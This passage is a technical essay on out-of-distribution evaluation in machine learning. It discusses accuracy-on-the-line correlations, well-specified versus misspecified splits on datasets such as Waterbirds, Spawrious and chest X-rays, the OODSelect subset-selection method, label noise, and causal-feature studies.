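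They converted both accuracies to the probit scale and calculated Pearson's correlation coefficient $R$, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one. They classified $R$ above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, $R$ below −0.3 as accuracy on the inverse line, and values in between as weak.

The table bases each verdict on the correlation where there is one, and otherwise on how the artificial dataset was constructed. The correlation for FMoW, a set of satellite images, is from Miller and colleagues. A dash marks a dataset that the follow-up did not cover.

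| Dataset | Task | OOD test | Models | $R$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Recognize seven kinds of object | Sketches | 2,804 | 0.81 | misspecified |
| VLCS | Recognize five kinds of object | Photos from another collection | 4,200 | 0.95 | misspecified |
| Terra Incognita | Recognize ten kinds of animal | New camera location | 2,980 | 0.89 | misspecified |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Detect tumours | New hospital | 944 | 0.99 | misspecified |
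| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Detect tumours | New hospital | 944 | 0.80 | misspecified |
| FMoW | Identify what a satellite image shows | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.99 | misspecified |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Different mix of groups mentioned, average accuracy | 710 | 0.98 | misspecified |
| Chest X-rays | Detect any abnormal finding | New hospital system | 1,800 | 0.85 | misspecified |
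| ColoredMNIST | Classify coloured digits | Colour agrees with the label 10% of the time | – | – | well-specified |
| ColoredMNIST | Classify coloured digits | Colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time | – | – | misspecified |
| Waterbirds | Tell landbirds from waterbirds | Balanced backgrounds | – | – | depends on the score |
| Spawrious | Recognize four dog breeds | Backgrounds exchanged between breeds | – | – | well-specified if the dog's appearance leaves any doubt |
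| Covid-CXR | Diagnose from chest X-rays | Change caused by the pandemic | – | – | depends on how far the correlation changes |

The cut-off of 0.3 is lenient, because at that value a line accounts for only 9% of the variation in OOD accuracy, and the theorem is about tight lines. Every measured correlation in the table is far higher, but some are much better evidence than others. A line accounts for 98% of the variation at Camelyon17's hospital 4, but only about two thirds on PACS and at hospital 5.

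A few extreme models can inflate Pearson's $R$, so Salaudeen and colleagues also report rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. The rank correlation is still 0.90 on CivilComments, but it drops to 0.67 on PACS, 0.61 on VLCS, 0.60 on Terra Incognita and 0.48 at hospital 5. Someone who looked only at the $R$ of 0.80 for hospital 5 could therefore overestimate how much ID accuracy helps in choosing between two good tumour detectors.

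### Different verdicts on one dataset

The two Camelyon17 results come from the same 944 models, so only the test hospital can explain the difference between them. Results vary even more across other studies of this dataset. Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and Teney and colleagues found a negative one.

The disagreement may come partly from which hospital each team tested. The standard WILDS test set for Camelyon17 has 85,054 image patches from one hospital, which Koh and colleagues chose because its slides looked the most distinctive. The hospitals in the follow-up have 129,838 and 146,722 patches, so neither is the standard one. The follow-up also used a much wider range of models than Teney and colleagues, who retrained only the last layer of ten similar networks. The 0.99 figure may therefore not hold for Camelyon17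 as a whole.

PACS has a similar discrepancy. Wenzel and colleagues found a vertical line when they compared photos with sketches, while the follow-up found a correlation of 0.81 with sketches as the OOD domain. Many of the networks in the earlier study had ID accuracies near 100%, which left little variation to correlate with OOD accuracy. The follow-up included networks trained from scratch, which probably spread the points out. It also trained on photos, art and cartoons together, so the two studies used different splits.

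Whether a split is well-specified depends on its training domains as well as its test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* provides an example by adding different fourth domains to ColoredMNIST. With the 10% domain held out, adding a 70% domain to training gives colour an average agreement of 80% with the label, and the split stays well-specified. Adding a 20% domain instead lowers that average to 63%, below the 75% for shape, and the split becomes misspecified.

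### Waterbirds and the choice of score

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds for the paper that introduced Group DRO. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of land or water. The label is the type of bird, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one.

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
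| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The background agrees with the bird in 95% of the training images and 50% of the test images. The background is therefore useless for predicting the bird at test time, although the correlation doesn't reverse. In the Gaussian example, that was enough for the invariant classifier to do better out of distribution.

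A variant of that example shows how much depends on the score. Suppose both types of bird are equally common and the bird's appearance is a normally distributed feature $C$ with signal $a = 1.5$, so that a classifier using only the bird has an accuracy of 93.3%. Let $G$ be $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land, and suppose that it is independent of $C$ once the label is known. A feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time changes the odds by a factor of 19, so the ID-optimal classifier predicts "waterbird" when

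$$2aC + G\ln 19 > 0.$$

The classifier's accuracy is $\Phi(a + (\ln 19)/(2a))$, or 99.3%, on images where the background matches the bird, and $\Phi(a - (\ln 19)/(2a))$, or 69.8%, on images where it does not.

| Score | Invariant classifier | ID-optimal classifier | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with the training mix (95% matching) | 93.3% | 97.9% | misspecified |
| Average with balanced backgrounds (50% matching) | 93.3% | 84.6% | well-specified |
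| Worst-group accuracy | 93.3% | 69.8% | well-specified |

The invariant classifier has the higher average accuracy when the background matches the bird in fewer than about 80% of test images. The balanced test set is far below this threshold. But Sagawa and colleagues report an average that weights each group by its share of the training data, which restores the 95% match. This average is close to an ID accuracy, so it will rise with ID accuracy across models.

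The weighted average also gives very little weight to waterbirds on land, the group where the background hurts accuracy most. They make up 1.2% of the training images, so a 30-point drop in accuracy on them lowers the weighted average by about a third of a point, which many researchers would not notice. On the balanced test set, the same drop would lower the plain average by 3.3 points.

The definition also applies to worst-group accuracy if the two ideal classifiers are compared on that measure instead of average OOD accuracy. The argument against a perfect positive linear correlation still holds because it uses only those two classifiers' scores.

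Trained models show a large gap between groups too. A classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) correctly classified 97.3% of landbirds on land but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% and an average accuracy of 93.4% for Group DRO on the same dataset. These figures come from different models, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of Group DRO alone. But the Group DRO result shows that a classifier can do well on every group. This is more direct evidence than a correlation because it gives some idea of what an invariant classifier might achieve.

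The background may not explain the whole gap. Only 23% of the training birds are waterbirds, so a model that favors "landbird" in ambiguous cases will raise its average accuracy but do badly on waterbirds against any background. A researcher could separate the two effects by balancing the number of waterbirds and landbirds while keeping 95% of each on their matching background.

Using worst-group accuracy does not guarantee a falling trend either. In the example, if the signal from the bird increases from $a = 1$ to $a = 2$, the ID-optimal classifier's accuracy rises from 96.0% to 99.2% on the training mix and from 31.8% to 89.7% on the worst group. ID-optimal classifiers for different values of $a$ would therefore show accuracy on the line even for the worst group, although the invariant classifier would have higher worst-group accuracy at each value. Teney and colleagues found the falling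 trend on Waterbirds by comparing several training methods.

### Comments and satellite images

CivilComments is a natural example of the same contrast. Classifiers on this benchmark tend to treat mentions of certain demographic groups as a sign of toxicity, which harms people who write harmless comments about those groups. The simple classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* correctly classified only 44.0% of non-toxic comments that mention Black people and 60.1% of those that mention Muslims.

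In the WILDS version, the association between mentioning a group and toxicity is much the same in training and testing. A model that exploits this association therefore gains accuracy on the test set too, so average accuracy is a poor way to detect the bias. The correlation of 0.98 in the follow-up fits this explanation. Worst-group accuracy is computed from separate scores for each combination of label and group mentioned, so harmless comments that mention a group are scored separately from toxic ones. Teney and colleagues used worst-group accuracy when they found a trade-off on this dataset.

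Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen and colleagues took CivilComments as a sign that spurious correlations are also a concern in language. The benchmark can still be misspecified when judged by average accuracy, because the data can contain a harmful association that doesn't lower the average when a classifier relies on it.

Like Waterbirds, FMoW uses the worst group's score as its OOD score, yet Miller and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy on it. The difference may be in how the groups are defined. An FMoW group is a region of the world and includes images with many different labels. Some of those images may agree with a spurious association while others contradict it, so a model's gains and losses can cancel within one region. A Waterbirds group has one label and one background, so in two of the four groups every image contradicts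 the association. Reporting the worst domain's score is therefore not enough to make a benchmark well-specified if each domain still contains the usual mix of spurious features and labels.

### Exchanging the backgrounds

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) designed Spawrious to have a much larger shift than Waterbirds. They used a text-to-image model to generate 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six kinds of background. This let them choose every combination of breed and background, including ones that would be hard to photograph in large numbers.

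In the easiest one-to-one version, each breed has its own main background in training, and a minority of every breed appears on a beach. The test exchanges the main backgrounds:

| Breed | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 97% desert, 3% beach | 87% desert, 13% beach | dirt |
| Dachshund | 97% dirt, 3% beach | 87% dirt, 13% beach | desert |
| Corgi | 97% jungle, 3% beach | 87% jungle, 13% beach | snow |
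| Labrador | 97% snow, 3% beach | 87% snow, 13% beach | jungle |

A classifier that used only the background would correctly label 94% of the training images. It would get all of the 92% that show a breed's main background, plus a quarter of the beach images by guessing. It would mislabel every image in the test domain.

In this split's training data, every dog in a desert is a bulldog. If a dog's appearance leaves even slight doubt about its breed, the ID-optimal classifier should therefore label any dog in a desert a bulldog. Suppose that appearance alone gives the right breed 98.5% of the time and never rules a breed out entirely. Using the background as well then raises ID accuracy to 99.9% and lowers OOD accuracy from 98.5% to zero. The split is then well-specified by a very large margin, even though the background adds only 1.4 points to ID accuracy.

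If the dog's appearance leaves no doubt about its breed, the definition stops being useful. A dachshund in a desert then has zero probability in training, so how a classifier labels such a picture doesn't affect its ID accuracy. One classifier could call it a bulldog and another a dachshund, and both would be ID-optimal. Whether the benchmark counts as well-specified would depend on which classifier someone chose for the comparison.

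Lynch and colleagues also made many-to-many versions, where two breeds share two backgrounds. In one, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on dirt and in jungles during training, while corgis and labradors appear in snow and on beaches. The test domain swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. The background only narrows the answer to two breeds, and in the test domain both are always wrong. Even a feature that is only 50% accurate by itself can therefore make a split well-specified.

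The way Spawrious was built is better evidence that it is well-specified than the lack of correlation between ID and OOD accuracy among trained networks. Those networks' ID accuracies covered too narrow a range to show most trends.

### The pandemic as a natural intervention

Real datasets where a spurious correlation changes this much are much harder to find. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, which are outside events, such as a pandemic, that change how features relate to the label. Covid-CXR applies this idea to chest X-rays.

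A pandemic can change which patients need an X-ray, where hospitals take it and which machine they use, all faster than they would change in ordinary clinical practice. Researchers also had few X-rays from COVID-19 patients early on, so they often pooled images from several sources, with different machines and patient populations. A network could then learn to recognize the source of an image instead of the disease.

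As an extreme case, suppose all the COVID-19 images in a training set come from one hospital and all the other images come from an older archive. A classifier that predicts from the source alone is 100% accurate in-distribution. If it is then tested on patients at that hospital, half of whom have COVID-19, it labels them all as positive and is 50% accurate. If an invariant classifier that uses the appearance of the lungs is 80% accurate in both settings, it is 20 points less accurate in-distribution but 30 points more accurate OOD, so the split is well-specified.

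But if the test set consists of new COVID-19 images from that hospital and new negative images from the archive, a classifier can still infer the label from the source. The split is then misspecified, even if every patient is new and the images come from a later month. Pandemic data are useful for testing only if the association between source and disease has weakened enough.

The chest X-ray dataset in the follow-up shows that testing at a new hospital does not guarantee a well-specified benchmark either. Salaudeen and colleagues trained on images from four collections and tested on a fifth, from another hospital system with its own equipment, patients and procedures. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was still 0.85, and the rank correlation was 0.84. One possible reason is that hospitals treat patients in similar ways, so a tube or other device still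 indicates illness in the new images. Another is that the 1,800 models relied on such devices to a similar extent. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need to know which images contain a device and compare the models' accuracies on images with and without one.

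## Can a misspecified test set contain a well-specified one?

A misspecified test set can contain a well-specified one, as ColoredMNIST shows. Suppose that colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images and in 80% of 10,000 test images. The split is misspecified, because a classifier that follows colour is 80% accurate on the test images, while the invariant classifier, which follows shape, is 75% accurate. Colour contradicts the label in 2,000 of the test images. If a researcher keeps those 2,000 and a random 5,900 of the others, colour agrees with the label in only 74.7% of the remaining 7,900 images. The invariant classifier is then more accurate, so this smaller test set is well-specified.

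To build that subset, a researcher has to know which images have a misleading colour, and nobody has the equivalent information for wildlife photographs or tissue slides. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* introduces OODSelect, which looks for such subsets using only the models' right and wrong answers. Kaplun and colleagues built CIFAR-10-Neg by scoring images one at a time, while OODSelect optimizes the whole subset together.

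### How OODSelect works

The method has four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID training data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out ID data.
2. Run every model on every OOD example and record the results in a table $Z$, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ classifies example $j$ correctly and 0 if not.
3. Fix a subset size $S$.
4. Search for the $S$ examples on which OOD accuracy falls most consistently as ID accuracy rises.

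Let $s_j$ be 1 if example $j$ is in the subset and 0 otherwise. The accuracy of model $i$ on the subset is then

$$\text{acc}^{s}_{OOD}(i)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_j Z_{ij}s_j,$$

and the search problem is

$$\min_{s\in\{0,1\}^d}\ \text{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{ID},\text{acc}^{s}_{OOD}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j s_j=S,$$

where $d$ is the number of OOD examples and the correlation is Pearson's, calculated across models on the probit scale.

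Nobody can check every subset. The number of ways to choose 55,000 images from 71,433 has more than 16,000 digits. Adding the best example one at a time does not reliably work either, because how much an example changes the correlation depends on which others are already in the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore let each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, so that an example can be partly in the subset, and replace the size limit with a penalty:

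$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\ \text{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{ID},\text{acc}^{s}_{OOD}\right)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

This version has a gradient, so the usual methods for training neural networks can minimize it. The minimization is run from several random starting points because it may settle on a subset that is good but not the best.

### Four models and six examples

A toy case is small enough to check by hand. In the table below, 1 means that the model got the example right.

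| Model | ID accuracy | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 | Ex. 6 | Accuracy on all six | Accuracy on 4, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 67% |
| B | 70% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 67% |
| C | 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| D | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 33% |

Across all six examples, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, and the correlation is 0.94 (using plain accuracies instead of probits). The lowest correlation for each subset size is:

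| Subset size | Best subset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 5 | −0.94 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6 | −0.89 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 6 | −0.26 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.63 |
| 6 | all | 0.94 |

Salaudeen and colleagues generally recommend the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Here, that subset has three examples, half of the test set. One of them is example 6, which only the best model gets right. It was included as the third example because the alternatives were worse. A large subset can therefore have a negative correlation even though better models do better on many of its examples.

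### Results on seven test sets

The next table gives the results for real datasets. Its last column gives the largest subset, among the sizes tested, for which both $R$ and the rank correlation are −0.3 or lower.

| Test set | OOD examples | $R$, all examples | Largest subset with $R$ at or below −0.3 | $R$, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Largest subset that passes on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
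| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 15,000 (10%) |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 30,000 (23%) |
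| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 20 (0.5%) |

The most striking case is the chest X-rays, where a plot in the paper shows a correlation of 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images, while the detailed results give 0.85 and −0.46. The negative correlation is much stronger in smaller subsets, at −0.99 on 30,000 images, or 42% of the test set. CivilComments may have a larger subset with a negative correlation than the table shows, because no sizes were tested between the one listed there and 50,000, where the correlation was back at 0.98.

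At the other extreme, the PACS correlation of −0.30 has a standard error of 0.17, and the rank correlation for the same 250 sketches is positive. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that such a small selection may be uninformative. They also say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions, but it does for hospital 5, where the rank correlation is positive for every subset of 20,000 images or more. A few unusual models may explain the negative slope there.

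The correlation also doesn't measure how steep the decline is. The 55,000 selected chest X-rays make up 77% of the test set, so accuracy on the other 23% has to rise steeply for the overall trend to be positive. Suppose that, between the weakest and strongest models, overall accuracy rises by 10 points and accuracy on the unselected images rises by 50. Accuracy on the selected images then falls by only about 2 points, but the correlation would still be −1 if all the models followed this trend exactly.

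In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of Salaudeen's co-authors, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The results don't support so strong a claim at the upper end of that range. The correlation there is −0.46, so a line accounts for about a fifth of the variation between models, and the best ID model need not be the worst on those X-rays. The abstract of the conference version is more cautious and says only that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples.

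### Does selecting by outcome guarantee the result?

OODSelect chooses examples because better models get them wrong, then reports this same pattern as a result. The result would be circular if the same models were used for both steps, and the effect could be very large.

Suppose that 1,080 models answered all 71,433 X-rays by flipping coins, so that their answers had nothing to do with their ID accuracy. By chance, about half of the images would still have a slightly negative correlation with ID accuracy. If a researcher selected $m$ such images using $N$ models, the correlation on the selected set would be about

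$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi N/(2m)}},$$

which is −0.98 in this case. The tiny chance correlations all point the same way, so they add up, while the rest of the noise averages out. But a new group of coin-flipping models would show a correlation near zero on the same images.

Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by dividing the models at random. They use 60% to select the examples (1,080 of the 1,800 chest X-ray models), 20% to choose the best search settings, and the last 20% to calculate the final correlations. The correlation of −0.99 on 30,000 X-rays comes from models that played no part in selecting those X-rays, so chance cannot plausibly explain it.

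A random split still puts closely related models, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, on both sides. In another test, Salaudeen and colleagues kept each architecture family on one side of the split, for example selecting with ResNets and testing with vision transformers. The correlations became weaker, but the conclusions stayed the same. So the effect is partly specific to an architecture family and partly shared by networks trained on the same data. Vision-language models that had not trained on the ID data did not show the falling trend.

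They also compared OODSelect with other ways of choosing a subset. Random subsets of more than a few hundred chest X-rays still showed a strong positive correlation, so a smaller test set does not by itself reverse the trend. Choosing the images farthest from the training data in CLIP's representation often gave positive correlations too, so an unusual appearance is not enough either.

The comparison with the most frequently misclassified examples is less reassuring. Salaudeen and colleagues say that this baseline gives correlations near zero, and conclude that OODSelect does not confuse spurious correlations with general difficulty. For small subsets the correlation is often exactly zero, probably because every model gets all of the hardest examples wrong, so accuracy does not vary between models. For larger subsets it can be clearly negative. It reaches −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest chest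 X-rays, although OODSelect reaches −0.98 at that size. At hospital 5, the two methods give almost the same correlation at 5,000 images (−0.43 for OODSelect and −0.44 for the hardest images), but the rank correlation is 0.40 for OODSelect and −0.63 for the hardest images, which therefore show a more consistent downward trend.

### Wrong labels in the test set

None of these controls rules out mislabelled test examples. If a healthy patient's X-ray is labelled "finding", a model that correctly classifies it as healthy is marked wrong. Better models are marked wrong on such images more often, whatever their architecture and whether or not they were used to select the images. On a two-class test set where every label was wrong, a model with 90% true accuracy would score 10% and one with 70% would score 30%. On the probit scale, the correlation between true and measured accuracy would be exactly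 −1.

How many wrong labels would it take? Suppose that a share $w$ of the labels in a subset are wrong and that a model gives the true answer with probability $p$, regardless of the label. Its measured accuracy is

$$(1-w)p+w(1-p)=w+(1-2w)p,$$

which falls as $p$ rises only if $w$ is above one half. For the 55,000 X-rays, that means at least 27,500 wrong labels, or 38.5% of the full test set. A perfect model would then score at most 61.5% on the full set, so a single model above that level would rule out this version of the explanation.

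A weaker version is harder to rule out. Suppose every model gets 50,000 of the selected images right and the other 5,000 have wrong labels. As true accuracy on the mislabelled images rises from 70% to 90%, measured accuracy on the subset falls from 93.6% to 91.8%. The easy images make the subset larger without changing the direction of the trend.

The X-ray labels are noisy enough to take this seriously. The OOD images come from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from one Boston hospital. Two automatic tools, NegBio and CheXpert, derived the labels from radiologists' written reports (*MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, 2019). *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) includes a report that CheXpert labelled as pneumonia, although the report concludes that there is nothing to suggest pneumonia.

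That error would not affect the task here, separating X-rays with any abnormal finding from those with none, because the patient also had visible signs of lymphoma. But two radiologists who reviewed a sample of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert labels for Rafferty and Rajan disagreed with a substantial number of them. The "No Finding" label also cannot record uncertainty, because the CheXpert tool marks it only as positive or blank (*VisualCheXbert*, 2021).

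Even a label that matches the report perfectly can disagree with the image. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) compared reports with images for 1,000 chest X-ray studies. In 239 studies the report was normal but reviewers of the image found something, and in 194 the report was abnormal but the reviewers found nothing. If 43% of the MIMIC-CXR labels were wrong in this way, that would be about 31,000 labels, more than the 27,500 needed. However, most of the studies had at least one reported finding, so they were not a typical sample, and some of the disagreements were about borderline cases, such as a slightly enlarged heart, where neither answer is clearly wrong.

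There is also evidence that wrong labels can favour better models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, larger networks reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones, so they scored higher against the original wrong labels and lower against the corrected ones. This could happen with the X-rays too, because the CheXpert tool labelled both MIMIC-CXR and one of the ID collections. If the tool consistently misreads reports about a certain kind of image, a model can learn the error in training and score higher for repeating it in testing.

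Wrong labels could therefore produce the falling trend only if they were largely random or followed different rules in the training and test collections. Different rules are quite possible, since the four ID collections have different annotation guidelines, and radiologists labelled one of them, VinDr-CXR, directly from the images. A model that learns one hospital's criteria for a reportable finding could lose accuracy at a hospital with different criteria, even if it uses no spurious feature.

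The source of the labels affects which models look best. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had radiologists label 650 X-rays from Cambridge and 735 from MIMIC-CXR twice, once from the image alone and once from the report alone. For some conditions, the best model under one set of labels failed under the other. The study left out "No Finding", so its results don't settle the question for OODSelect, but the same procedure could. Radiologists could relabel a random sample of selected and unselected images without knowing which were which. If accuracy on the selected images still fell as ID accuracy rose under the new labels, wrong labels would not be the explanation.

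The results on the Camelyon17 tumour slides are weak evidence against the simple version of the objection, that most of the labels in the subsets are wrong. If they were, models that are usually right about the true class would score below 50%, but all the models scored above chance on these subsets. On Terra Incognita, some models scored near or below chance.

### What the selected images have in common

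If the selected images share a recognizable property, a spurious feature becomes a more convincing explanation. The chest X-rays are the best images to check for such a property, because they come with clinical and demographic records.

The share of images labelled "No Finding" is almost the same in the selected subset (39%) as in the full test set (38%), so a change in class balance is an unlikely cause. Salaudeen and colleagues did find statistically significant differences in sex, race, the combination of sex and ethnicity, support devices, and "Pleural Other", a category for less common conditions of the lining around the lungs.

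"Pleural Other" has a prevalence of 61% in the full set and 68% in the subset. These figures can't be shares of all the images, since only 62% have any finding, so they probably count only images whose record mentions the condition. The selected and unselected images differ by more than these 7 points, because the subset makes up most of the full set. If records mention the condition equally often in both groups, its prevalence among the unselected images is about 38%.

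Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and enlargement of the central chest. The difference in prevalence is indirect evidence for this. Plotting each model's accuracy on those patients against its ID accuracy would test it directly.

Support devices include chest tubes, so a difference in how often they appear is consistent with the models using devices as a shortcut. But how often images with a device show an abnormality matters more than how common devices are. Suppose 90% of training images with a device show an abnormality. If only 60% of the selected images with a device do, a model that relies on devices will lose accuracy on the selected images. If the share is still 90%, the model won't, even if devices are twice as common. Statistical significance doesn't help much either, because with tens of thousands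 of images even a tiny difference is significant.

For the other datasets, the evidence is mostly visual. In Terra Incognita, the unselected images include centered bobcats in daylight, while the selected ones include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. Daylight is a plausible spurious feature, but partly hidden animals are also harder to recognize, which would lower accuracy even without a spurious feature.

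Salaudeen and colleagues also asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images. Some descriptions of Terra Incognita were sensible, such as motion blur and glare. But the description of VLCS included "x-ray or radiographic", although the dataset consists of photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The researchers call the results inconsistent and add that some features may be impossible for people to see or describe.

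OODSelect tends to choose the same examples at different subset sizes. It searches separately for each size, so a larger subset does not have to contain a smaller one. In the toy case, example 6 is in the best subsets of three and four but not in the best subset of five. On the real datasets, subsets of neighbouring sizes overlapped more than random ones would. This suggests that OODSelect is finding something stable in the data, but a fixed set of mislabelled images could produce the same overlap.

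### A falling trend and the formal definition

A split is well-specified if the invariant classifier has higher OOD accuracy than the ID-optimal one, but OODSelect does not measure the accuracy of either classifier. It shows a trend across trained models, and none of those models may be close to invariant. In the Gaussian example with a strengthened spurious feature, OOD accuracy also fell as ID accuracy rose, even though the invariant classifier had the lowest OOD accuracy of all.

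Wrong labels can satisfy the inequality in the definition. Suppose an ID-optimal classifier has 92.1% accuracy and an invariant one has 84.1%. On images whose labels are all wrong, they score 7.9% and 15.9%, so the invariant classifier scores higher even though both do worse than a coin flip. The assumption that the core features keep the same relation to the label rules this case out. OODSelect cannot check that assumption because its only information is which answers match the labels.

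A genuine well-specified subset does not require a harmful shift between domains either. In the ColoredMNIST example, held-out images from the training distribution have a colour agreement of 85%. Keeping all the images with a misleading colour and enough of the others gives a well-specified subset containing almost 60% of the held-out images. The size of a subset is therefore hard to interpret unless the same search is also run on held-out ID data. If an equally large subset exists there, the new hospital or camera location did not cause the models' weakness, which was already present in the training domains.

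Such a weakness can still matter. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge the view that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in aggregate, but reply that some harmful associations, such as the one between gender and occupation, are widespread enough to appear in both training and test data, much as in CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy can reveal the resulting failures when the groups are known. Otherwise, OODSelect can help researchers decide where to look.

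To show that a selected subset is well-specified, a researcher would have to identify the feature and train a model that does not use it. For the X-rays, the researcher could balance the training data so that devices are equally common in images with and without a finding. If that model had lower ID accuracy than ordinary ERM models but higher accuracy on the selected images, and radiologists had checked the labels of those images, this would be good evidence that the subset penalizes reliance on devices.

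## How often do real shifts make spurious features harmful?

Salaudeen and colleagues regard a misspecified split as a fault in the benchmark, but the split may also accurately reflect real shifts. If so, a harsher benchmark would measure protection against shifts that rarely happen.

Which description is right depends on how often spurious correlations weaken enough in practice for the invariant classifier to be more accurate out of distribution. Wenzel and colleagues studied 172 pairs of datasets and found no trend of out-of-distribution accuracy falling as in-distribution accuracy rose. This suggests that such shifts are uncommon, but nobody knew which features their networks used. Survey answers and medical records allow a more direct test because each feature is a named column that researchers can leave out.

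### Sixteen tasks with named features

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compares models that use only causes of the label with models that use every available feature. Causes are natural candidates for stable features because a mechanism, such as the effect of smoking on the lungs, should work the same way everywhere. The comparison covers 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of them from the TableShift collection.

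Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner:

- A causal feature almost certainly affects the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature.
- The arguably causal features include all the causal ones, plus features that may plausibly affect the label and features where the influence could run both ways.
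- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the label.
- The remaining features have no clear causal link to the label.

Education, past smoking, sex and marital status, for example, are causal features when the task is to predict diabetes. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because they affect the risk of diabetes but people also change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure is anti-causal, because diabetes makes it more likely.

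On all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest ID and OOD accuracy, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features did at least as well as those that used the causal ones, again within the margin of error. The main comparison involved 42,000 trained models.

The table gives approximate OOD accuracies from the plots for five of the tasks. Each range covers the best models for every set of features and a model that always predicts the more common label, so the gap between causal features and all features can't be larger than the range.

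| Task | Training domain | Test domain | Causal features | All features | Range of OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | Rest of the US | New England | 4 | 23 | 60–80% |
| Voted in a presidential election | Rest of the US | The South | 8 | 54 | 60–80% |
| Death in hospital | Other insurance | Medicare | 5 | 7,491 | 87–89% |
| Unemployment | High school diploma or more | No diploma | 11 | 26 | 95–96% |
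| Diabetes | White | Other races | 4 | 25 | 82.5–83.5% |

The extra features could therefore add at most about 20 points on income, but only about one point on unemployment or diabetes. Some of these comparisons are not very informative, because always predicting "no diabetes" is already right for more than 80% of people.

The causal features were also so weak on 7 of the 16 tasks that models restricted to them essentially predicted the more common label for everyone. For deaths in hospital, the five causal features are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, which leaves out everything doctors measure during the stay. A model with only these five is probably far from the invariant classifier. The arguably causal set, with 1,445 features for that task, is a fairer substitute, but it didn't beat the full set either.

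When the domain changed, accuracy dropped significantly less on seven tasks with all the features than with only the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller drop on just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where their model predicted the majority label and so had little accuracy to lose.

The most surprising result is that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved OOD accuracy on all five tasks that have them. Models that used only the anti-causal features did no better ID than always predicting the more common label, and on two tasks they did extremely badly OOD.

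### How much can sixteen tasks show?

Causal features won in none of the 16 tasks. Even if the tasks were independent random draws from the shifts that occur in practice, this result would be compatible with causal features winning in up to 17% of those shifts, at the 95% confidence level. The real uncertainty is larger because the results are not independent. Four of the tasks use the same census survey, and two use the same intensive-care records.

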